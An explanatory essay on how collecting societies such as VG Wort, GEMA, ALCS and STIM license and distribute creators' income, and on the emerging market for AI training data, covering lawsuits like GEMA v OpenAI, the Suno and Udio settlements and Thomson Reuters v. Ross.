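### Following €100 through a German society

VG Wort, the German society for writers and their publishers, collected €150.6 million in 2025. Its annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025*, gives enough detail to trace where €100 of this money goes.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| VG Wort collects | €100.00 |
| Running costs, after fees earned from other work | −€8.01 |
| Interest on money awaiting payment | +€2.99 |
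| Pension and hardship funds for writers and publishers | −€2.37 |
| Left to distribute | €92.61 |
| Authors' part | about €71 |
| Publishers' part | about €22 |

The last two rows are approximate because they use the split from the 2025 payout, which distributed the previous year's income. The running costs are similar to those of other licensing bodies. VG Wort puts running costs at 9 percent of its domestic income, and the News/Media Alliance gives 10 percent as an example of what a licensing agent might charge. GEMA, the German society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, reported a cost rate of 14.1 percent on a much larger income of €1.34 billion.

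VG Wort's largest source of income is a levy on devices that people can use to copy text, which brought in €60.5 million. Photocopiers and multifunction machines accounted for two thirds of that, and phones, tablets and computers for most of the rest. German law lets people make certain copies without asking and gives authors a right to payment in return. Authors can't forbid this copying, so the system resembles a compulsory licence, although societies and industry associations negotiate many of the rates. Manufacturers probably pass some of the levy on to their customers.

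The authors' share varies a great deal.

| Payments in 2025 | To authors | To publishers | Authors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts on the internet | €39.3m | €9.9m | 80% |
| Academic books | €17.5m | €9.4m | 65% |
| Television | €16.1m | €0.6m | 97% |
| Radio | €9.3m | €1.2m | 89% |
| Fiction and public libraries | €7.9m | €3.8m | 67% |
| Copying of newspapers and magazines | €7.5m | €1.4m | 84% |
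| Academic articles | €6.5m | €5.8m | 53% |

Television writers keep nearly everything, probably because many scripts never had a publisher.

VG Wort then has to divide the money between individual works. It can measure the use of online texts that writers and publishers have tagged. In 2025 there were 38.9 million of these, and the system counted 37.4 billion visits to them. Nobody can count the photocopies that students make of an academic book, so VG Wort sets a flat rate. In 2025 it paid authors €1,818 per book and €3.50 per page for articles. Flat rates cost little to administer and benefit obscure authors, but they do not pay more to authors whose books people copy most.

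Most payments are small. The 55,502 authors in the fiction and libraries category received an average of €142, and the 47,713 who wrote online texts averaged €823. Publishers of online texts averaged nearly €27,000, since each has many texts. The annual report gives no medians, and a few high earners may be pulling these averages up. If 100 musicians shared €100,000 as unevenly as academic critics of Europe's longer term of protection for recordings assumed, the top twenty would average €4,250 and the other eighty less than €190.

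The pension fund does more for the few writers it reaches. In 2025 it paid €4.9 million to 1,575 authors, an average of about €3,100 each. Most of this went towards private pensions. Full-time freelance authors can apply for a one-time pension grant of up to €10,000 once they turn 50. A publisher or an AI company that licensed the same works directly would have no reason to pay for such a fund.

### The publishers' half

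VG Wort used to give publishers a much larger share. For decades it generally split payments equally between authors and publishers, much as the Anthropic settlement does by default. Martin Vogel, a copyright expert and author, sued VG Wort, arguing that publishers had no right to this money. Two lower courts agreed, and Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, upheld their rulings on 21 April 2016, according to The Bookseller's *German industry rocked by Federal Supreme Court ruling*.

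The court reasoned that a society may pay only those who hold the rights it manages, and that the law gives the payment for private copying to the author. Publishers usually have no claim of their own to this payment, as the law firm SKW Schwarz's *German Federal Supreme Court* (2016) explains. Publishing a book therefore did not entitle them to a fixed half of the author's payment, however long the practice had lasted.

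The ruling also applied to past payments. EMMA, the European magazine publishers' association, said in *German Federal Court ruling highlights urgent need for clarification* that publishers would have to set money aside for repayments, and warned that a good number might close. In November 2016 a Berlin court applied similar reasoning to music. Two members of GEMA, Bruno Kramm and Stefan Ackermann, had argued that the publishers' share of their income belonged to them, because they alone had given GEMA their rights.

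Klaue reports in *Ökonomie des Genies* that from that December, publishers wrote to authors and translators pointing out that they could waive their back payments for 2012 to 2016. The court had awarded authors the money but had not given them any more bargaining power, so an author who was owed €500 and hoped to sell the same publisher another book had a good reason to sign a waiver. Some may also have wanted to help a small publisher survive.

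The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2016), examined how legislators could restore publishers' share of the statutory payments. One option was for authors to agree to that share in a standard contract. Publishers have since regained a share, and VG Wort's distribution plan contains a section on the new rules. An Austrian law that took effect in 2022 entitles a publisher to an "appropriate" share unless the author's contract excludes it (JUSLINE, *§ 57a UrhG Verlegerbeteiligung an gesetzlichen Vergütungsansprüchen*).

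Suppose VG Wort has €1,000 to distribute for a book. Before 2016 the author would have received €500. The court's ruling entitled the author to the full €1,000, and at the 2025 rates for fiction and academic books the author gets between €650 and €670. Changes in the law alone moved hundreds of euros between author and publisher, which suggests that legislators can set the pass-through share. Publishers therefore have good reason to lobby over it.

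In another lawsuit, filed in 2019, an academic author challenged VG Wort's payments to the editors of collected works and to a fund for academic publishing. The lower courts found both unlawful. The Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether societies may spend authors' income on cultural projects, and an adviser to that court gave an opinion in February 2026. Flechsig, in *No cultural funding from a collecting society at its own discretion* (2026), stresses the limits the opinion places on societies. SAA, a group of societies for screenwriters and directors, interprets it in *The role of CMOs beyond revenue collection* (2026) as support for their cultural role. A grant to a struggling author may do more good than an extra €5 for every author, but the money for it belongs to other authors.

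### British and Swedish licences for AI

The British scheme began with an agreement between a publishers' society (PLS) and an authors' society (ALCS), which ALPSP (2025) announced in April 2025. The societies asked the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) to develop a licence for AI companies to use published text. The licence would cover training, further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, and systems that look up documents while answering a question. CLA aimed to launch it in the third quarter of 2025. In March 2026 the societies were still inviting publishers to opt in, which Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme* calls the first phase.

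The licence is meant for owners who can't get a direct deal. Serena Dederding of the CLA told a UK Parliament committee that direct deals tended to be between larger AI developers and larger publishers and news companies. An ALCS survey reported by Publishers Weekly found that about 81 percent of the authors who replied would welcome a collective licence. Authors join through ALCS and publishers through PLS, so an author's money should not pass through the publisher.

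CLA's *Generative AI Solution for Businesses* offers the licence, with protection against third-party copyright claims, to developers of large models, other companies and public bodies. It lists no price, and customers can ask for terms suited to their plans. This flexibility could help a small developer get a cheap licence for a modest project. But without a public tariff, the developer can't tell whether a larger rival got a better deal, and authors can't estimate what they might earn.

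In Sweden, the music society STIM launched an AI licence in September 2025. Its first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets people make covers and AI-generated songs. Composers take part only if they expressly agree, and RouteNote reported that the pilot covered a limited number of works. According to Music Business Worldwide, STIM describes the licence as open to any AI company that meets its criteria. Songfox's example shows that a small developer can buy a collective licence, but it is not yet clear whether the licence offers enough music to compete with larger rivals.

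STIM requires its customers to use technology that tracks AI-generated songs. Its preferred supplier, Sureel, estimates which human works influenced each song, and STIM uses these estimates to divide the money. CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, a statement from the international federation of authors' societies, says this makes revenues "auditable in real time". An audit could confirm that Sureel had followed its method, but not that the method measures influence accurately. A model learns from all its training songs together, and there is no agreed way to measure how much each one contributed to a new chorus.

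Both schemes are voluntary for developers too, so they will earn money only if developers think they need permission. VG Wort's income from text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text, fell from €440,000 in 2024 to nothing in 2025. It earned €1.7 million, about 1 percent of its income, from licences for companies' internal electronic uses, some of which involve AI. In March 2026 a House of Lords committee urged the British government to take a "licensing-first" approach, according to DLA Piper (2026). The committee opposed any broad new exception that would let commercial developers train without a licence, because that would reduce demand for schemes like the CLA's.

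### GEMA's lawsuit and India's compulsory licence

GEMA sued OpenAI to establish that AI developers need a licence. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* says GEMA accused OpenAI of using the lyrics without a licence to train two of the models behind ChatGPT. The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. According to GEMA's account of the ruling, the models contained copies of the lyrics and OpenAI should have acquired the rights.

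The case later moved to Munich's Higher Regional Court, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists it as pending there. The first ruling covered only those nine songs, and the European Audiovisual Observatory noted that a Hungarian case before the EU's Court of Justice would address some of the same questions. GEMA had also sued Suno over musical compositions. If the ruling survives, GEMA will be able to bargain for composers who could not have afforded to sue OpenAI themselves.

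GEMA has also designed the licence it wants developers to buy. Its *Two components* describes a standard royalty with a minimum payment that depends on how much the AI system produces. The first component would apply to every company that offers generative AI services in Germany. The minimum would ensure that composers get something from a service that makes little or no money, but it could be hard on small developers.

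Suppose developers owe 10 percent of their revenue or one cent per generated song, whichever is higher. These rates are invented.

| Developer | Revenue | Songs generated | 10% of revenue | One cent a song | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with mostly free users | €20,000 | 5 million | €2,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Large company | €100 million | 500 million | €10 million | €5 million | €10 million |

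The minimum leaves the start-up owing more than it earns but doesn't affect what the large company owes. Charging it only above a certain number of songs would avoid this problem.

India proposed a compulsory licence in a working paper that its industry department released on 8 December 2025. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully if they paid statutory royalties. Creators could not withhold their work, as Legal Service India explains. AI Spectrum India reports that the department's committee also considered voluntary and extended licences and found them unsuitable.

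The Indian royalties would depend on a developer's revenue and apply retrospectively, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*. Developers would pay the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, a new non-profit body that associations of copyright owners would set up. They would owe nothing until they launched a model commercially, as The Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* reports. This would be the most favourable of the four approaches for small developers, because a student or a start-up could train on the same works as a large company and pay only if the model made money.

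According to LexisNexis, an official told reporters that the government would probably amend the Copyright Act to establish the system. It was still a proposal in May 2026, when Scaria (2026), in *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?*, questioned whether it amounted to a tax. The comparison is fair in one respect, because a share of revenue rises with a company's success even if copyrighted works contributed little to that success. But a tax could fund anything, whereas these royalties are supposed to reach copyright owners, so the plan depends heavily on how the new body would divide them.

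### Dividing money when nobody can measure use

An AI-written paragraph usually can't be traced to particular books the way a photocopy can be traced to the page it reproduces. A society that received €1 million from an AI licence for 10,000 books would therefore have to divide the money by a rule that doesn't depend on tracing outputs to books.

| Rule | What an author might receive | Who does well |
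|---|---|---|
| Same amount for each book | €100 | Little-known authors |
| Payment by length | €50 for a short novel, €200 for one four times as long | Authors of long books |
| Payment by sales or library loans | €5,000 for a bestseller, €2 for a forgotten novel | Famous authors and their publishers |
| Payment by estimated influence on the model | Depends on the method | Unclear |

The figures are invented, but the choice is real, and it matters to working creators almost as much as the price of the licence. Equal payment seems fairest when nobody knows which books mattered. Its serious weakness is that someone could use AI to write a thousand books and claim for all of them. A society would need to check that a human wrote each book, or limit payments to books that had found some readers. For web writers, VG Wort's records of visits to online texts could be used to check readership.

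The payment for each work also depends on how many works share the money. Technology companies told the U.S. Copyright Office that a leading model needs tens of billions of works. Even if only ten billion works shared $1 billion, each would earn 10 cents, less than it would cost to send the money. This is mainly a problem for a scheme that tries to pay everyone for everything, though the companies used it to argue against licensing altogether. If the same $1 billion went to 50 million professionally published works, each would earn $20 before costs. The public would then get nothing for its posts and photographs, but would lose at most 10 cents on each.

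### Monopoly, undistributed money and opting out

A society that represents nearly all the works in its field can offer a useful licence, but it has few competitors and can charge too much. Hotels in the Czech Republic had to pay the society OSA for televisions and radios in empty rooms, and the Czech competition authority objected. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that charging hotels without regard to actual occupancy may be an abuse of a society's dominant position, as LexBlog reports. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a society that charged the full rate for a model that hardly used its members' works.

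American courts have accepted licences covering a society's entire catalogue where customers could still buy from individual owners. But the Authors Guild told the Copyright Office that the risk of antitrust lawsuits was holding back new societies that would set prices for writers. Antitrust rules can leave weaker sellers worse off, because thousands of writers who agree on a common price may break the law, while a handful of record labels can each negotiate alone. The Office asked the Justice Department for guidance, including on whether an antitrust exemption would help.

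Independent arbitration can keep prices reasonable, but it takes a long time. VG Wort began arbitration proceedings at the end of 2020 over digital course materials at German universities. It reached an agreement with the federal and state governments only in early 2026, subject to the approval of the finance ministers. The agreement covers uses going back to 2017, but VG Wort expects the first money in 2027, ten years after the earliest of those uses.

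Societies also hold a lot of money. At the end of 2025 VG Wort had set aside €212 million to distribute to authors and publishers, about 1.4 times its income for the year, according to VG Wort's *Transparenzbericht nach § 58 VGG für das Geschäftsjahr 2025*. Most of this is probably awaiting routine payment, because the society normally pays out each year's income in the following year. It also has a search tool for money whose owners it can't identify or find. Finding owners would be a much bigger problem under an AI licence that covered millions of people who had never heard of the society.

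German law requires societies to publish their costs, their undistributed income, what they pay their managers and the licence requests they have refused. An accounting firm reviews parts of this report, though the firm notes that this gives less assurance than a full audit. Few companies that buy or sell training data disclose nearly as much. VG Wort's members also vote on the rules for dividing its money, but only 1,429 of the roughly 368,000 authors and publishers it represents are members. They may not have the same interests as someone who receives €142 a year.

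Another problem with extended licences is that they treat silence as consent. Some authors will never hear about the licence and others will not understand how to opt out, so a low number of opt-outs is weak evidence that authors approve. In the ALCS survey, 72 percent of authors wanted to keep the right to opt out of a collective licence, including many who would presumably never use it.

The U.S. Copyright Office agreed that requiring owners to opt out conflicts with the principle of consent. It said any opt-out should be simple enough for people without legal or technical expertise and should not require them to contact each AI company separately. It was more critical of compulsory licences, which can take years to set up and are hard to remove once an industry depends on them. It considered extended licences a less intrusive solution where voluntary licensing fails, because owners can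 opt out and the price remains negotiable.

The Office nevertheless thought it premature to introduce either kind of licence for AI training. It recommended letting the voluntary market develop and considering extended licences only for particular types of work where that market had clearly failed. Hardly any respondents to its consultation wanted a compulsory licence, and views on extended licences were mixed. Some groups representing visual artists supported an extended licence for their field, where thousands of people own a few valuable pictures each. Record labels and the stock photography company Getty Images opposed one for their own works because they could already sell licences directly.

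The Office's caution is reasonable while courts are still deciding whether developers need permission, but waiting favours companies with large catalogues of high-quality, easily identifiable works. The Office itself says direct licensing works best for these companies. They can sell licences now, while illustrators and novelists wait for evidence that the market has failed them. The Office also suggested that developers could pay a percentage of revenue instead of a large sum in advance, which would help small companies enter the market. In a voluntary market, however, large owners don't have to offer such terms.

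## Markets for AI training data: who sells, who buys and who is shut out

Since 2023, news groups, forums, image libraries and record labels with large catalogues have sold AI developers access to their material directly, without waiting for collecting societies. Critics of training rights expect this market to enrich a few sellers and protect the few developers that can afford to pay them. There is much better evidence that a few sellers take most of the money than that licences protect the largest developers.

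### What the known deals add up to

Most prices are secret, and the known ones come from company filings and leaks. The Wall Street Journal reported what OpenAI pays News Corp and what Amazon pays the New York Times. Adweek reported what OpenAI pays the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith, and Bloomberg reported what the image library Shutterstock earns from AI developers. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) lists Google's $60 million licence for Reddit's content, and *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists two smaller deals for music and images.

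| Seller | Buyer | Reported price | Length | Approximate value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | Several AI developers | $104m in 2023 | Various | $104m |
| Reddit | Google | $60m a year | Several years | $60m |
| News Corp | OpenAI | Over $250m, partly in credits | Five years | $50m |
| New York Times | Amazon | $20m to $25m a year | Several years | $22.5m |
| Dotdash Meredith | OpenAI | At least $16m a year | Several years | $16m |
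| Freepik (images) | Unnamed AI firms | About $6m | Unknown | $6m |
| SourceAudio (music) | ElevenLabs and Music.AI | $10m | Several years | $5m |

The last column assumes that Freepik received its money in one year and that SourceAudio's deal lasts two years. On that basis, the seven sellers earn about $264 million a year, 81 percent of which goes to Shutterstock, Reddit and News Corp. Shutterstock's figure combines several buyers. Google, OpenAI and Amazon pay 93 percent of what the other six sellers earn.

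These percentages are rough because they mix different years and because reporters are more likely to hear about a $250 million deal than a $25,000 one. Rob Kelly, who tracks the market, had logged 99 AI licensing deals by September 2026 (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026). Some large deals stay hidden for a while. Condé Nast's multi-year licence with Meta became public when the publisher's former chief executive, Roger Lynch, disclosed it (Davies, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, 2026). No record label appears in the table because the labels have kept their prices secret.

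Kelly also finds that training is becoming a smaller part of these deals, as publishers increasingly sell the use of their articles in chatbots' answers. OpenAI's licence with News Corp already covered both current and archived journalism and let OpenAI display it in answers to users (OpenAI, *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp*, 2024). A developer has to copy an archive only once, but it needs new articles every day. That may be why Anthropic, which had long relied on fair use, made its first payment to a news publisher, the Associated Press, in November 2026 (Ehsan, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, 2026). The same month, Yahoo became the first customer of a collective licensing scheme for publishers whose articles appear in AI search (Guaglione, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*, 2026). This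 shift suits newspapers better than novelists or illustrators, who have finished works to sell but no daily supply of new ones.

### What reached the people who made the material

Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts, but its terms of service let the company license them to others. Reddit reported more than a billion posts and 16 billion comments in the prospectus for its 2024 public share offering. It let some of its most active users buy shares at the offering price but gave them no share of the licence income. If Reddit had passed on all of Google's $60 million a year, each post or comment would have earned about a third of a cent a year. Someone who had written 1,000 comments would have received about $3.50 a year, so the money matters much less to each user than to Reddit.

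Staff journalists usually have no claim either, because American law treats their employer as the author. France is an exception. Its 2019 law giving press publishers a related right also entitled journalists to an appropriate share of the income, and *Le Monde* has agreed to pass on a quarter of its AI licensing revenue to its journalists. Like the session musicians covered by the European fund, they did not have to negotiate individually.

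Freepik licensed about 200 million images for roughly $6 million, or 3 cents each. At that price, a photographer with 1,000 images in the library would get $30 even if Freepik passed on all the revenue, so raising photographers' share would do little for them.

Book authors have done better. HarperCollins licensed non-fiction titles to Microsoft for $5,000 each and split the money equally with the authors who opted in. The Authors Guild considers half too small a share, but $2,500 is more than the roughly $1,560 an author gets under the default split in the Anthropic settlement. Sellers can ask more for distinctive work, and Microsoft bought selected books, whereas Freepik sold pictures in bulk.

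Some of the most valuable data comes from people who were not trying to create anything. *The Economics of AI Training Data* lists a $200 million, three-year deal for anonymised patient and genetic records held by Tempus, a health technology company. The deal is worth about $67 million a year, more than Google's deal with Reddit. The patients have no property right in their medical histories that would entitle them to a share.

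### The record labels' settlements with Suno and Udio

Universal, Sony and Warner sued two AI song-generation start-ups, Suno and Udio, in June 2024, accusing them of training on the labels' recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Warner settled with Udio the next month and then with Suno, which also bought the concert-listing service Songkick from Warner. All three settlements came with licences for new AI music services.

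The labels obtained these licences before any court had decided whether the training was fair use. Complete Music Update attributes the rush of deals to the risk that AI companies would eventually owe billions in damages. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, and the possible statutory damages in their two cases show how large that risk is, assuming that the labels registered every recording in time and that each one counts as a separate work.

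| Case against Suno | Recordings | Minimum damages | Maximum damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 560 | $420,000 | $84 million |
| September 2026 | 60,202 | $45 million | $9.0 billion |

Investors valued Suno at $2.45 billion in November 2025. Suno could probably have raised the sum at stake in the 2024 case, but the maximum damages in the new case are more than three times that valuation. A label with a large catalogue can create this pressure even if it has little chance of winning the maximum.

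In its settlement with Warner, Suno agreed to shut down its original model and build a new one with labels, using only licensed music (Axios, *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*, 2026). *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reported that it was doing so by early September 2026. Nine days later Universal and Sony filed a second case, alleging that Suno had found a roundabout way to train its new v6 models on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026). They sued separately because the judge would not let them add the extra recordings to the original case (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026). Sony likewise filed a separate suit against an AI music generator in New York (Law360, *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit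 Against AI Music Generator*).

Suno has asked the judge to pause the second case until he rules on fair use in the first. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) gives 22 June 2027 as the deadline for the decisive motions. The labels also accuse Suno of bypassing a technical lock when it downloaded songs from YouTube. That would be a separate violation, so a ruling that training is fair use might not end the dispute.

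As soon as it settled with Universal, Udio stopped letting customers download the songs they had made, which led to complaints and an apparent exodus of paying users, according to Newsday. They had paid for a service that let them keep their songs. The labels had good reason to want the change, because downloaded songs can compete with theirs on streaming services.

### What musicians get from the settlements

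Universal said its artists would receive money from both the settlement and the new licences, according to Bloomberg's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025). Universal did not disclose the price of the deal, so outsiders can't calculate what share artists will receive. It was also unclear whether labels could include all their artists without asking them, which Complete Music Update called the big question. Warner said artists would decide whether new AI songs could use their names, voices and compositions. That control over the software's output is valuable to artists, but it doesn't let them veto training.

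Session musicians may get nothing from AI licensing. Their union, the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), sued Universal and Warner in June 2026 for licensing recordings to AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*. The case depends on Article 21(a) of the union's agreement with the labels, which the AFM interprets as requiring labels to notify the union and negotiate payment whenever they put a recording to a new use (Houghton 2026, *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*). The labels reply that the article sets no rate for AI, so the parties should settle the matter in contract talks, not in court.

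The missing rate makes it hard for a judge to award a particular sum, but it is no reason to exempt the labels from notifying the union. The AFM also notes that the labels had accused Suno and Udio of harming human musicians. If the judge lets the case continue, the labels may have to disclose their AI contracts and the recordings they licensed, which would give musicians the first good evidence of what their work earned. Europe's approach to old recordings, applied to AI revenue, would have avoided much of this dispute. If American labels had to put 20 percent of that revenue into a fund for session musicians, a $50 million licence would yield the musicians $10 million without a lawsuit.

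Independent musicians own their recordings but can't threaten Suno as a major label can. At the minimum of $750 per recording, a musician certain to win would need at least 67 registered recordings to recover $50,000, the hypothetical cost of a lawsuit used earlier. Class actions are therefore their best chance, and *Class Action Lawyers Fight for Indie Artists Exploited by Generative AI Training* (Boisvert, 2026) describes several that lawyers have filed. *Suno Offers Cash As Formidable Lawyer Joins Artists' Lawsuit* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Suno offered independent artists cash grants in the same week that prominent class action lawyers joined a case against it. Musicians who don't receive a grant gain no right to payment, even if Suno used their songs.

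Suno has admitted in court that it trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, so it very probably used independent music too. A catalogue smaller than a major label's can still support a lawsuit. In October 2026 the music company Reservoir sued Suno over 1,050 songs and filed a separate case against Anthropic, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026).

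Licences also do little about competition from AI music. By July 2026 the streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new uploads, though many of these tracks may have no audience.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, adds headnotes to court opinions. Each headnote is a short summary of one point of law, linked to the passage it summarises. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Thomson Reuters owns a registered copyright in the headnotes.

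Ross Intelligence began in 2014 as a student project at the University of Toronto and raised about $13 million. It wanted to let lawyers ask a question in ordinary language and get back relevant passages from court opinions. Ross first tried to license Westlaw's material for training. But Thomson Reuters does not let anyone use Westlaw to develop a competitor, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023), so Ross could not have bought permission.

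Ross then hired LegalEase to write roughly 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". LegalEase's writers used Westlaw headnotes to frame thousands of the questions, and the "great" answers were usually the passages Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. Ross's software learned from these examples which passages answer which questions, but it never showed customers the headnotes.

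Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020. That December, Ross announced that it would close because the lawsuit had prevented it from raising money (LawNext, 2020). Its service ended on 31 January 2021, but insurance kept paying for its legal defence. Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's antitrust claims in September 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *Thomson Reuters Gets Antitrust Claims Axed in AI Copyright Suit*, 2024). In February 2025, he ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and could not rely on fair use, reversing much of his earlier opinion (LawNext, 2025).

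A federal appeals court upheld that ruling on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the three judges in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The judges found that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose, to compete directly with Westlaw. In early November Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

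Critics object that the ruling comes close to letting a company own the law. If there are only a few ways to state a legal rule, a copyright in the wording is almost a copyright in the rule itself. Courts can refuse protection in such cases under the merger doctrine, and Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges got it wrong. ROSS Intelligence (2025) also stressed that it had used only about 21,000 of more than 28 million headnotes, or 0.076 percent.

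There is also a good argument for Thomson Reuters's side. Ross could have paid lawyers to write questions without looking at headnotes. At a hypothetical $20 each, 25,000 questions would have cost $500,000, which a company with $13 million could afford. Ross might not have made legal research cheaper either, because the court found that its prices were "in line with" Westlaw's. But lawyers lost a choice of supplier. Ross sent its customers to three other services, including Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023.

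Ross Intelligence closed in 2021, four years before it lost its copyright case against Thomson Reuters, and the closure matters more to other start-ups than the ruling. A small company that trains on an incumbent's material needs money for its defence and investors who will accept years of uncertainty. A stronger fair use rule would help such a company only if a court could apply it quickly. Working creators gained nothing from the closure, since Thomson Reuters' own staff write the headnotes at issue in the case.

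The trade associations of America's record labels and music publishers backed Thomson Reuters, telling the court that training a competing service on copyrighted works "cannot qualify as fair use", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). They were presumably concerned about AI music generators such as Suno rather than legal research.

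### Why firms withhold data

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti offer a general explanation for refusals like Thomson Reuters' in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). Data differs from most property because many people can use it at once. Ten companies can learn from the same headnotes, for example, so society gains when the owner shares them widely.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms collect data as people buy their products and use it to become more productive. A firm can sell its data to others, but each sale makes it more likely that a competitor will replace it. It will sell only if

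price > increase in the chance of being replaced × value of its business.

Suppose a legal database is worth $50 million to its owner, and a rival offers $3 million for its data. If the sale adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the owner will lose its business, it costs the owner $5 million on average, so the owner refuses. Selling to a company in another industry might add only 1 point, an average cost of $500,000, so the owner would accept $3 million.

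If consumers instead own the data in Jones and Tonetti's model, they have no reason to limit themselves to a single buyer, because they care about their privacy but don't mind if one firm replaces another. Consumer ownership comes close to the best outcome in the model. Jones and Tonetti also find that banning the sale of data to protect privacy can be very harmful, because each firm then learns only from its own customers.

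The known deals fit this explanation reasonably well. Reddit has licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI, neither of which runs a rival forum, while Thomson Reuters refused a company that wanted to replace Westlaw. But the argument for individual ownership fails if a platform regains control of the data through its terms of service, because the platform then has the same reasons as any other firm to refuse a rival.

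Jones and Tonetti's consumers also differ from working creators in what they risk. A shoe buyer does not lose their job when a shoe company shares its sales records, but an illustrator may lose work to an AI model trained on her pictures. She therefore has the same reason as Thomson Reuters to refuse a buyer. Giving creators ownership may protect them without making training data easier to buy.

### Why one person's data can be nearly worthless

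In *Too Much Data* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors identified another problem with individual ownership. Data about one person often reveals something about others. When your neighbours have sold their data, a buyer already knows a good deal about you, so your own data sells for less.

Suppose Anna and Ben have similar health risks, and each would want $10 to reveal their own. Let ρ be the correlation between the two risks, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they move together exactly. If Ben reveals his, a buyer can predict a share ρ² of the variation in Anna's. She has less privacy left to protect, so she will accept

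price = $10 × (1 − ρ²).

| Correlation | What the buyer already knows about Anna | Price she will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $10.00 |
| 0.5 | 25% | $7.50 |
| 0.9 | 81% | $1.90 |
| 0.99 | 98% | $0.20 |

The same is true of Ben if he expects Anna to sell. With a correlation of 0.9, the buyer can get both people's data for $3.80, although together they lose privacy worth $20. If the information is worth only $6 per person to the buyer, the sale still goes ahead, even though Anna and Ben lose more than the buyer gains. They could refuse if they trusted each other to hold out, but the buyer could still get information worth $12 for $11.90 by paying Ben his full $10 and Anna $1.90.

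This model is about privacy, but training data has a similar problem. A developer that already has 10,000 explanations of how to boil an egg will pay almost nothing for the next one, even if it needs the collection as a whole. If the collection is worth $1 million to the developer, the average explanation is worth $100, but a website bargaining alone can threaten to withhold only its own, which the developer would hardly miss. A seller that controls thousands of works can ask for a price closer to the average. That is one reason the money goes to Reddit and Shutterstock, and why a collecting society could get small owners a better price than they could get alone.

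Owners of unusual material are in a stronger bargaining position, because a developer can't replace a detailed book on an obscure subject with material it already has. But most people's posts and holiday pictures are easy to replace, so a property right in them would probably earn the public very little money.

### Licence fees and the cost of computing

Licences are said to protect large AI developers because a start-up could be unable to pay a price that is trivial to OpenAI. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. OpenAI's payments to News Corp and Dotdash Meredith, roughly $66 million a year, would add 1.3 percent to that. Even if its other licences cost four times as much as those two, all of them together would add less than 7 percent.

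The table compares the $60 million that Google pays Reddit each year with several computing budgets. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. The middle-sized and small budgets are hypothetical.

| Developer | Computing budget | A $60 million licence as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research and training in 2024 | $5 billion | 1.2% |
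| Well-funded start-up | $100 million | 60% |
| DeepSeek, final training run of V3 | $5.6 million | 1,070% |
| University project | $200,000 | 30,000% |

A fixed price is a far greater burden on small developers than on large ones, but sellers can charge smaller buyers less. They have reason to, since a university is unlikely to pay $60 million. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes deals made by smaller AI companies, such as the one between the search start-up Perplexity and the newspaper group Gannett. The cost of negotiating with many owners is harder to reduce without a collecting society.

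For the most powerful general models, the cost of computing is a much bigger obstacle than licences. A start-up that got every book and newspaper for free would still need billions of dollars' worth of computing to match OpenAI. Licences can matter more in specialised fields, where training is relatively cheap and one owner may hold much of the best material. Ross worked in such a field, and so do the companies that generate music. Axios concluded from the Suno and Udio settlements that record labels have a great deal of leverage over start-ups, especially when the labels act together.

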